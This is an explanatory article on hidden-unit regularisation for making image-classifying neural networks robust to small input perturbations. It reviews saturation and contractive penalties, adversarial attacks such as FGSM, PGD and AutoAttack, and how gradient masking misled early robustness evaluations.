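# Regularising hidden-unit responses to make neural networks robust to input perturbations

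## Hidden units, input perturbations and the case for regularising

Hidden-unit regularisation is a family of methods for making neural networks less sensitive to small changes in their input. A network that classifies photographs can label a picture correctly and then mislabel it after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The methods change the network's training, or sometimes its design, so that its hidden units, the computing elements between input and output, respond almost identically to a picture and to a slightly altered copy. The idea goes back to the 1990s, but most of the experiments came after 2013, when researchers showed how easily a deliberate search finds such alterations.

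### Layers, responses and the Jacobian

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes the network as linear functions interleaved with activation functions, and hidden units as features that are not directly observed but help with prediction. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get its pre-activation. It applies its activation function to this sum and passes the result, called its response or activation, to the next layer. The final layer gives one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score.

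Two activation functions are very common. The sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any pre-activation $a$ to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest at $a=0$, where its slope is 1/4, and almost flat when $a$ is far from 0. A unit on a flat part of the curve is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input barely change its response. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs $\max(0,a)$, so its slope is 0 for negative pre-activations and 1 for positive ones.

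How far does a response move when the input moves a little? For one unit with one input, the derivative answers this. A layer has many inputs and many outputs, so the derivatives fill a table, the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ the Jacobian is $DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each unit's activation function at its current pre-activation. The chain rule of calculus then gives the Jacobian of any deeper layer as a product with one such factor for every layer passed through, latest layer first, as *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) sets out. For the responses $h^{(3)}$ of a third hidden layer to an input $x$, the product is:

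$$\frac{\partial h^{(3)}}{\partial x} = D_3 W_3\, D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1$$

Reducing the weights in the $W$ matrices or the slopes in the $D$ matrices can make the network less sensitive to input changes, and most methods in this field do one or the other. Because the factors multiply, modest amplification in each layer compounds. Ten layers that each double a change can make it about a thousand times larger if their directions of greatest stretch line up.

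The sensitivity of a layer or network at a given input is the size of its Jacobian there. Researchers measure that size by either the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a small change in the input. Sensitivity is local, so it can be low at one image and high at another. The Lipschitz constant is the global counterpart, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between any two inputs.

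Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions on its training data get worse. Regularising means training on loss $+\ \lambda \times$ penalty instead, where the experimenter chooses $\lambda$ to set how much the penalty counts. A contractive penalty, for instance, grows with the size of the Jacobian of the hidden responses.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

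The modern problem dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label a set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion of the images altered for AlexNet was under 1% of the pixel range. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

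Szegedy and colleagues compared chosen distortions with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. A chosen distortion of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small sigmoid network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. The failures therefore depend heavily on the direction of the distortion, not just its size. The directions also carry over between networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples against one, and enlarged the distortion to 0.1. The other network got 43% of these wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

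Until then, many researchers had assumed that a network that generalises well must at least behave well on inputs very close to its training examples.

To say how large an alteration is, one needs a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in each pixel, add, take the root. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the single largest change to any pixel. A perturbation budget states a norm and a limit, and an attacker may do anything inside it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fixed the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour photographs, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. (A digital image usually stores brightness in 256 levels, so 8/255 means that no pixel value moves by more than eight levels.)

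These budgets are convenient, but few people defend them as a realistic model of attackers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded setting highly limited. They still recommend it because it is precise enough to test and because a network that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. A network that passes may still fail in those settings.

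### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a weighted sum to explain why small input changes can have large effects. For example, a hidden unit might receive all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, every pixel adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the pre-activation, for a total increase of 784 × 0.001 = 0.784.

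In general the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the change per pixel, $m$ is the average weight size and $n$ is the number of pixels. It grows with the number of pixels even though the $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays the same. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.001 × √784 = 0.028, or 28 times smaller, which is roughly why noise is a poor attack.

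How much the 0.784 shift changes a unit's response depends on its activation function and starting pre-activation. For a sigmoid unit at 0, an upward shift raises the response from 0.50 to 0.69. For a sigmoid unit at 6, a downward shift of the same size lowers the response only from 0.998 to 0.995. A ReLU with a positive pre-activation passes on an upward shift in full.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to input perturbations because they are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers like ReLUs because they behave linearly and are easy to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay on the steep middle of the curve for the same reason. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable, and any method that restrains hidden units has to deal with this tension.

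### How researchers attack a network

The same linear view gives a very cheap attack. Compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, which says for each pixel whether brightening it would make the network's error larger or smaller. Keep only the signs, and move every pixel by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), where $y$ is the correct label. It needs one gradient computation per image. With a generous budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

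FGSM takes one large step using a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. It starts at a random point within the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step, and pulls the image back if it leaves the allowed region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test, and its results show why the choice of attack matters. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images. With a budget of eight brightness levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

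The first of those numbers is the network's clean accuracy. The other three are candidates for its robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute this share exactly for a network of useful size. An attack gives only an upper bound, which a better attack may lower by fooling the network on images that survived the first. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and the budget used.

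Weak or badly tuned attacks were common enough that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled a package that leaves the user nothing to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and works on the usual classification loss (cross-entropy)
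- the same algorithm with a different loss, one that does not change when the network's scores are all multiplied by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, which ignores gradients altogether and searches by trying out changes and watching the network's outputs

They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it cut robust accuracy by more than 10% for 13 of the classifiers. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences, and explicitly not as a definitive one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it.

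The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. They also attach a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient-based attacks, because this should not happen if the gradients are useful to an attacker.

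### Adversarial training and masked gradients

The main rival to regularising hidden units is adversarial training: make adversarial examples against the network while it learns, and train it to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size did next to nothing (86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another). Mądry and colleagues restated the procedure as a contest between two optimisers,

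$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

in which the inner one looks for the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ and the outer one adjusts the weights $\theta$ to cope with it. They used PGD for the inner search. Networks that they trained against FGSM at large budgets learned to handle FGSM and had no resistance to PGD at all.

That last result is a mild case of gradient masking, in which a network has plenty of adversarial examples but lacks the informative gradient that gradient-based attacks need to find them. Croce and Hein give a clear demonstration. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, so every adversarial example remains one. But the probability that the network assigns to its answer becomes so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in the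 computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no gradient to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 network, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it tests. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats this as part of the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. Defences have done poorly against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Researchers proposing new defences then began to run adaptive attacks themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020)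 tested thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

This applies to hidden-unit regularisation more than to most defences, because a penalty on sensitivity makes gradients small on purpose. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists minimising gradients during training among the common defence strategies, and warns that denying attackers gradient information does not stop them from constructing adversarial examples. Someone running PGD may struggle to tell whether a network has become insensitive to perturbations or merely hard to differentiate.

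### The argument in four premises

Papers in this field rarely spell out the case for regularising hidden units in full. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. A perturbation reaches the output only by changing hidden responses.
2. If sensitivity is low at the training points, then perturbations of the size attackers use cause only small changes, on new inputs as well.
3. Training can lower sensitivity without losing the responses that classification needs.
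4. Higher accuracy under attack shows that the network has become less sensitive, and not that the attack has failed.

The opening premise is close to true by construction. A plain layered network is a chain of functions, each fed only by the one before, so if no hidden response changes then neither does the output. A network with a direct connection from input to output would be a counterexample. The more practical worry is how little the premise says about amounts. Later layers can magnify a small change in hidden responses into a large change in the scores, so restraining one layer may achieve nothing if the weights above it grow to compensate. (Szegedy and colleagues already suggested bounding the amplification of every layer for this reason.)

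Premise 2 relies on two extrapolations. One is from a point to its surroundings. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) derives the usual justification from a Taylor expansion, in which the change in the output is the Jacobian times the perturbation, plus higher-order terms that are negligible when the perturbation is small enough. Whether 8/255 is small enough is an empirical question. Suppose the earlier sigmoid unit with 784 inputs has weights ten times larger, ±1, and a pre-activation of 7. The slope there is about 0.0009, so the unit looks insensitive, and the derivative predicts that moving each pixel by 0.01 will change the response by 0.007. In fact, the pre-activation can fall by 7.84, which moves the unit from the flat part of the sigmoid to the steep part and lowers its response from 0.999 to 0.30.

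The other extrapolation is from training images, where the penalty applies, to unseen images. The premise would be false if a network had small Jacobians at its training points but still had many adversarial examples within the budget, around either those points or test images.

Reducing hidden-unit sensitivity can also lower accuracy. A network whose hidden responses never change is useless, because it must respond differently to a 3 and a 7 to tell them apart. The hope is that training can make the network less sensitive to input changes that do not matter while keeping it sensitive to those that do. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent such a function, which is constant near each training point but differs between them. Training may not find it, however. In their experiments with networks built from quadratic units, every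 network that resisted perturbation strongly enough also had a high error on its own training data. Croce and colleagues found that all the RobustBench networks with high robustness at 8/255 had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks, though extra training data narrowed the gap. The best of those robust networks came from adversarial training, so this is only indirect evidence about penalties on hidden units. Premise 3 would fail if any reduction in sensitivity large enough to help against attacks consistently lowered clean accuracy so much that the method was not worth using.

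The fourth premise is about evidence, and a single good adaptive attack can refute it for a given method, by bringing accuracy back down where the original attack could not. Short of that, Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- one-step attacks beat iterated ones
- attacks without access to the network's internals beat attacks with it
- an unlimited budget does not give the attacker 100% success
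- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none
- a larger budget does not raise the attacker's success rate

Later authors treated a clean result on all five as proof that a network does not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, arguing that some masked networks do not show the signs. Croce and colleagues measured sensitivity directly and found that, for a fixed architecture, ordinary training produces networks that are significantly less smooth than robust ones. That fits the premise, but the robust networks had already held up under AutoAttack. If a new regulariser has been tested only against FGSM or a few steps of PGD, one would expect a small measured gradient whether or not the method works.

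## Pushing hidden units into saturation

One way to make a network less sensitive is to train its hidden units to saturate. *Merging back-propagation and Hebbian learning rules for robust classifications* (Jeong and Lee, 1996) did this by adding the slope of every hidden sigmoid to the training error, so that training reduces both the network's mistakes and its slopes. In the Jacobian product $D_3W_3\,D_2W_2\,D_1W_1$, the added term shrinks the $D$ factors but does not constrain the $W$ factors.

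### A Hebbian term in the training error

Take one hidden unit with pre-activation $a = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$ and response $h = \sigma(a)$. The slope of the sigmoid is $h(1-h)$, which costs almost nothing to compute once the response is known. The chain rule gives the effect of each weight on this slope:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_k}\,h(1-h) = (1-2h)\cdot h(1-h)\cdot x_k$$

The first factor is the derivative of $h(1-h)$ with respect to $h$, the second is the derivative of $h$ with respect to $a$, and the third is the derivative of $a$ with respect to $w_k$. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, so the penalty contributes

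$$\Delta w_k \;\propto\; (2h-1)\,h(1-h)\,x_k$$

This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. When the input is positive, the weight grows if the response is above 1/2 and shrinks if it is below. Either way, the pre-activation moves further from 0. The push is strongest at responses of about 0.21 and 0.79 and approaches zero as the unit saturates. The resemblance to Hebb's rule is clearer for tanh units, whose responses run from −1 to 1, because the update is proportional to the response times the input, $h\,x_k$, scaled by the slope, $1-h^2$.

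Jeong and Lee reported that the rule made the output less sensitive, sped up learning and made networks more robust, with negligible extra computation. In their simulations, networks classified binary patterns or matched them with stored partners. The work came 17 years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, so the results are not evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

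*Multi-layer Neural Network with Hybrid Learning Rules for Improved Robust Capability* (1994), an earlier Korean paper on the idea, contrasts it with methods that restrict the weights. Leaving the weights unrestricted looked like an advantage then, but it later turned out to be the method's main weakness.

Related work in the following years moved to forecasting. Jeong, Lee and Lee (1997), in *Hybrid learning algorithm with low input-to-output mapping sensitivity*, applied the rule to a task in which each forecast becomes an input to the next. Low sensitivity is useful there because an early error otherwise grows as it is fed back. *A neural network with adaptive learning algorithm of curvature smoothing* (1997) combined weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with a Hebbian term that smooths the network's function.

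Han, Huang and colleagues (2005) report the clearest numbers for this family in *A Modified Learning Algorithm Incorporating Additional Functional Constraints Into Neural Networks*. They trained networks with eight hidden units fifty times per method. On iterated forecasts of sunspot counts, the slope penalty cut the mean squared test error from 0.188 to 0.138 with almost no change in the training error. On one-step forecasts of a chaotic laser, the test error fell from 0.0059 to 0.0040 while the training error rose from 0.0003 to 0.0016, which is the pattern one hopes to see from a regulariser.

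Han and colleagues also proposed a variant that reduced the laser error to 0.0033. It penalises each squared weight in proportion to the slope of the unit the weight feeds, so a large weight adds almost nothing to the penalty once its unit has saturated.

### Distance to the nearest flat region

The idea reappeared in work on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, wanted an autoencoder that reconstructs inputs resembling its training data and fails on everything else. A unit on a flat region transmits no small changes, which limits what the network can reconstruct. They therefore penalised the distance from each pre-activation $z$ to the nearest point where the activation function $f$ is flat:

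$$f_c(z) = \inf_{z' \in S} |z - z'|, \qquad S = \{z : f'(z) = 0\}$$

A ReLU is flat for all negative pre-activations, so the distance to the flat region is $\max(0,z)$, the ReLU's own output. Saturating a ReLU therefore means switching it off, and the penalty becomes the familiar one that keeps most hidden responses at zero. A sigmoid is never perfectly flat, and for such functions Goroshin and LeCun suggested the absolute slope $|f'(z)|$, the term Jeong and Lee had used.

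They compared their penalty with the contractive penalty, which for a single layer is

$$\sum_i f'(a_i)^2\,\lVert W_i \rVert^2$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights into unit $i$. The saturation penalty keeps the slope and drops the weights. It is cheaper, since it needs one term per hidden unit instead of one per pair of input and hidden unit. But it also gives training an easy way out, because enlarging a unit's weights pushes its pre-activation towards a flat region at no charge. Goroshin and LeCun saw this happen in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the weights into the hidden layer grew and narrowed the range of inputs over which the units responded.

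In another experiment, they trained an autoencoder on black-and-white MNIST digits using units whose response is a straight line clipped at both ends, and the penalty had no effect. Hidden units that merely copied scaled pixels were already on the flat parts of the response, so they incurred no penalty, even though flipping a pixel completely changes the response of a unit that copies it.

Saturation also makes training difficult, because a unit on a flat region passes back no gradient. A heavy penalty at the start would freeze many weights near their random initial values. Goroshin and LeCun raised the penalty weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, training for 30 passes through the data at each step.

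### Saturated networks under FGSM

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, adapted this penalty to defend classifiers. They were motivated by a difference between artificial units and biological neurons. An artificial unit adds up hundreds of inputs, so many tiny changes can accumulate into a large one. In a biological neuron, they argued, electrical activity in the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) limits simple addition to between ten and a few hundred inputs, and leaves much of the dendritic tree far below or far above its threshold. They trained ordinary networks into a similarly switch-like state, without modelling dendrites, by penalising every layer, including the one that produces the output scores.

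They rejected the contractive penalty of the Deep Contractive Network, a 2014 defence, as computationally demanding for wide layers and harmful to accuracy. For their own penalty, they called a gradual increase in $\lambda$ essential. They raised it from 0 to 1.74 in steps of 0.001 for the sigmoid network, but only to about $4\times10^{-8}$ for the ReLU network.

Nayebi and Ganguli tested their networks on MNIST, using FGSM with a budget of 0.25 per pixel. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, as well as the two fully connected networks. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images, then under FGSM.

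| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

Saturation outperformed adversarial training for every network without using any adversarial examples, and it reduced clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the adversarially trained networks had used FGSM examples, and Mądry and colleagues soon found that such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD.

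Nayebi and Ganguli also tried attacks that take many steps towards a chosen wrong label. These usually fooled the ordinary network within ten steps. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they had not fooled the saturated network even after 30 million steps. Attacks using L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates curvature, failed on the saturated sigmoid network in most cases after 1,000 steps.

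These failures look suspicious in hindsight because the paper's update rules set no limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the 3 with a picture of a 7. The following year, Athalye and colleagues listed the failure of an unlimited attack as one of the signs of masked gradients.

To explain the robustness, Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and tracked the output probabilities. The probabilities changed fairly smoothly in the ordinary network, but in the saturated network they stayed almost constant over long stretches and then jumped. At the jump, the saturated network was highly sensitive to only one direction of change in the input, whereas the ordinary network was sensitive to several. They thought both properties probably made attacks harder. But they looked for jumps only along the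 line between two images, and there may be a much closer jump in a direction they did not try.

They offered a further explanation that does not depend on saturation. Their saturated networks had heavy-tailed weights, most of them near zero and a few very large. Consider a linear classifier that compares an input with two perpendicular prototypes, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and give it $w_1$ itself as the input. A perturbation $\Delta$ causes a mistake when $(w_2-w_1)\cdot(w_1+\Delta) > 0$. The unperturbed part contributes $-\lVert w_1\rVert_2^2$, and the best attack with a per-pixel budget of $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The attack therefore needs

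$$\epsilon > \frac{\lVert w_1\rVert_2^2}{\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert_1}$$

For a given Euclidean length, a vector with a few large entries has a smaller sum of absolute values than one with many medium entries, so heavy-tailed weights raise the threshold. In simulations, artificial heavy-tailed weights raised it by almost 40% relative to the input's average brightness, and weights drawn from the saturated network's own layers raised it by up to 300%. However, the example favours heavy-tailed weights because its input is the prototype itself. Making the weights heavy-tailed therefore changes the image as well as the classifier, whereas a real attacker starts from images that do not depend on the weights.

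### Gradients that round to zero

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained three-layer sigmoid and ReLU networks with the same penalty and at first got much the same result. FGSM cut the accuracy of their ordinary networks to 2.5% and 0.2%, but left the saturated ones at 96.6% and 98.0%.

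In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The nonzero elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack left these images unchanged. On images with at least one nonzero element, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

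Rounding stops the attack by making the computed gradient exactly zero, whereas a small gradient would still have a sign to follow. For example, a sigmoid unit with a weight of 40 and an input of 0.5 has a pre-activation of 20. Its true response is about 0.999999998, but 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks usually use, stores this as exactly 1. The computed slope $h(1-h)$ is then exactly 0, and the attacker cannot tell whether to raise or lower the input. If the attacker multiplies the pre-activation by 0.1, only when computing the gradient, the response becomes 0.88 and the slope 0.105. The slope is positive, so the attacker can tell that lowering the input will reduce the response. Lowering it by 0.5 reduces the original unit's response to 0.5.

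Brendel and Bethge's attack worked on this principle. They reduced the gain of the sigmoids (the factor that multiplies each pre-activation), computed the gradient in this modified network, and tested the resulting images on the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. When they varied the gain, FGSM was highly successful at gains below one thousandth and much less so as zeros appeared in the gradient. In the ReLU network, the saturation was in the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, so they scaled down the scores instead. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

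| Saturated network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code and said that unintended differences in implementation or parameters could matter, so they could not be certain that the attack would also break Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. Their copies did not match the originals exactly. The ReLU copy, for example, had a clean accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 95.24% for the original. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type of network with the best original results.

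Even so, the reply leaves little reason to believe in the defence. The copies resisted plain FGSM and had the same heavy-tailed weights, but a slightly better attack still fooled them. The long iterative attacks are weak evidence for the defence because they used gradients from the same kind of saturated network. Nayebi and Ganguli noted that the image kept changing during the 30 million steps, so those gradients cannot all have been zero. But Brendel and Bethge suspected that the few nonzero gradients left in such a network are rounding errors or numerically unstable, and if so, extra steps need not help.

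The problem also occurs without saturation penalties. Athalye and colleagues classify gradients spoiled by numerical instability as a type of obfuscated gradient, and the ReLU case is much like the one Croce and Hein later demonstrated by rescaling a network's scores. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still identifies underflow and rounding as key reasons why attacks using the cross-entropy loss overestimate robustness.

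### Small slopes beside steep ones

Exact arithmetic would not fix the defence, because the large weights that flatten a unit's curve at one point make it steeper elsewhere. For example, two sigmoid units without biases, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of 10, each receive an input of 0.5. An attacker then lowers the input to 0.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response at 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
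| Slope with respect to the input | 0.235 | 0.066 |
| Change predicted from the slope | −0.118 | −0.033 |
| Actual change | −0.122 | −0.493 |

At the starting point, the saturated unit is less than a third as sensitive as the other one, but its response moves four times as far as the other unit's and fifteen times as far as its own slope predicts. The larger weight flattens the curve at 0.5 by compressing the transition into a narrow band around 0, raising the slope there from 0.25 to 2.5. This increases the unit's Lipschitz constant tenfold, even though its penalty falls.

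A step of 0.5 is twice the MNIST budget for one pixel. But in a unit that reads all 784 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.25 can produce the same shift of 5 in the pre-activation with an average weight of only 0.026, if no pixel reaches the end of its valid range.

Saturation can still help if the weights stay modest and the pre-activations lie far from 0, because a perturbation then has to be large to bring a unit back to the steep part of its curve. Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, applied the slope penalty to simulated analogue hardware, in which random noise enters the hidden responses. At first, training saturated the units by enlarging the hidden weights, which also amplified the noise enough to push units back into the steep region and cancel the benefit. Duque and colleagues then added a light penalty on the weights after the first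 layer.

With both penalties, strong random noise (variance 1.0) reduced accuracy by 4.77% on MNIST, compared with 41.52% after ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the reductions were 7.22% and 53.86%. Masked gradients cannot explain these gains, because random noise does not use gradients. However, random noise is a much weaker test than perturbations whose direction an attacker chooses. The penalties also lowered noise-free accuracy from 98.06% to 95.62% on MNIST and from 87.78% to 85.37% on Fashion-MNIST.

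Flat regions in the activation function do not reliably make a network less sensitive either. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) drew on more than 335,000 trained networks to compare pairs that differed only in whether they used ReLUs or HardSigmoids, whose response is a straight line clipped at 0 and 1. All the compared networks classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The ReLU networks tended to have smaller Jacobians at test images, which Novak and colleagues describe as contrary to intuition, since a ReLU's response has no upper limit. They did not apply a saturation penalty. Their measure captures the average effect of tiny random perturbations, so the comparison does not show how either kind of network would fare under attack.

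Their measure has a blind spot similar to the one in the saturated networks. It uses the Jacobian of the output probabilities, and they showed under simplifying assumptions that the part for the correct class varies roughly as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. This expression, which is also the slope of a sigmoid, is close to zero both when the network is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong. In their tests, some misclassified images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

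## Contractive penalties applied layer by layer

A contractive penalty depends on the weights as well as the activation slopes, because it measures the Jacobian of the hidden responses directly. Researchers first used it to learn features from unlabelled images. In 2014 it became the basis of the Deep Contractive Network, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as perhaps one of the earliest defences against adversarial examples.

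### The contractive autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which turns an input $x$ into hidden responses $h$, and a decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, trained one to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[\, L\big(x, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda\, \lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2 \,\Big]$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the hidden responses with respect to the input. For sigmoid units, the single-layer formula given earlier becomes:

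$$\lVert J_f(x)\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2$$

Computing this costs about as much as computing the reconstruction error.

On its own, the penalty would make every hidden response constant. The reconstruction error prevents this, since nobody can rebuild an image from numbers that never change. A very small example shows how the two terms settle. Suppose there are two inputs and one linear hidden unit. The first input varies around 0 with variance $v$, and the second is always 0. The encoder weights are $a$ and $b$, and the decoder reuses them. The average squared error plus the penalty is then

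$$v\big[(1-a^2)^2 + a^2b^2\big] + \lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

A nonzero $b$ only increases the loss, so training sets it to 0. The best value of $a^2$ is $1-\lambda/2v$, which is 0.9 when $v=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$. The unit therefore stays sensitive to the input that varies in the training data but not to the other. If $\lambda$ reaches $2v$, $a$ falls to 0 as well and the unit becomes useless.

If the decoder had its own weight $c$, training could make $a$ tiny and set $c = 1/a$, which would give a perfect reconstruction with almost no penalty. Rifai and colleagues shared weights between the encoder and decoder throughout, which rules this out.

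Real images vary along directions that correspond to changes such as a slight shift or rotation of an object. Rifai and colleagues expected the hidden responses to stay sensitive to these changes and become insensitive to most others. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the contractive encoder's Jacobian did have fewer large singular values (stretching factors along perpendicular directions) than the Jacobians of the other autoencoders they tried.

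They tested the features by using each encoder to initialise a classifier with 1,000 hidden units, then training the classifier on labelled images. On MNIST, the test error was 1.14% with the contractive autoencoder and 1.78% with an ordinary one. Before the labelled training, the contractive encoder's average Jacobian norm was about 24 times smaller than the ordinary encoder's.

Much of that reduction came from saturation. On average, 86% of the contractive encoder's units had responses below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% of the ordinary encoder's. But an autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise reached nearly the same Jacobian norm with only 18% of its units saturated, so its small norm must have come largely from smaller weights.

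Including the weights only partly fixes the problem with the saturation penalties, because a unit with a lower penalty can still respond more to a perturbation. In the earlier comparison of sigmoid units with weights of 1 and 10, the unit with weight 10 would also have had the lower contractive penalty, although its response changed four times as much.

Rifai and colleagues measured contraction away from the data by taking a real image and a random point at a chosen distance from it, then comparing the distance between these two inputs with the distance between their hidden responses. In the contractive encoder, contraction was strongest near the image and weakened with distance, until saturation became the dominant effect at about the largest distance between two training examples. These measurements average over random directions, so they provide little information about the worst direction.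 Rifai and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, which nobody had yet described.

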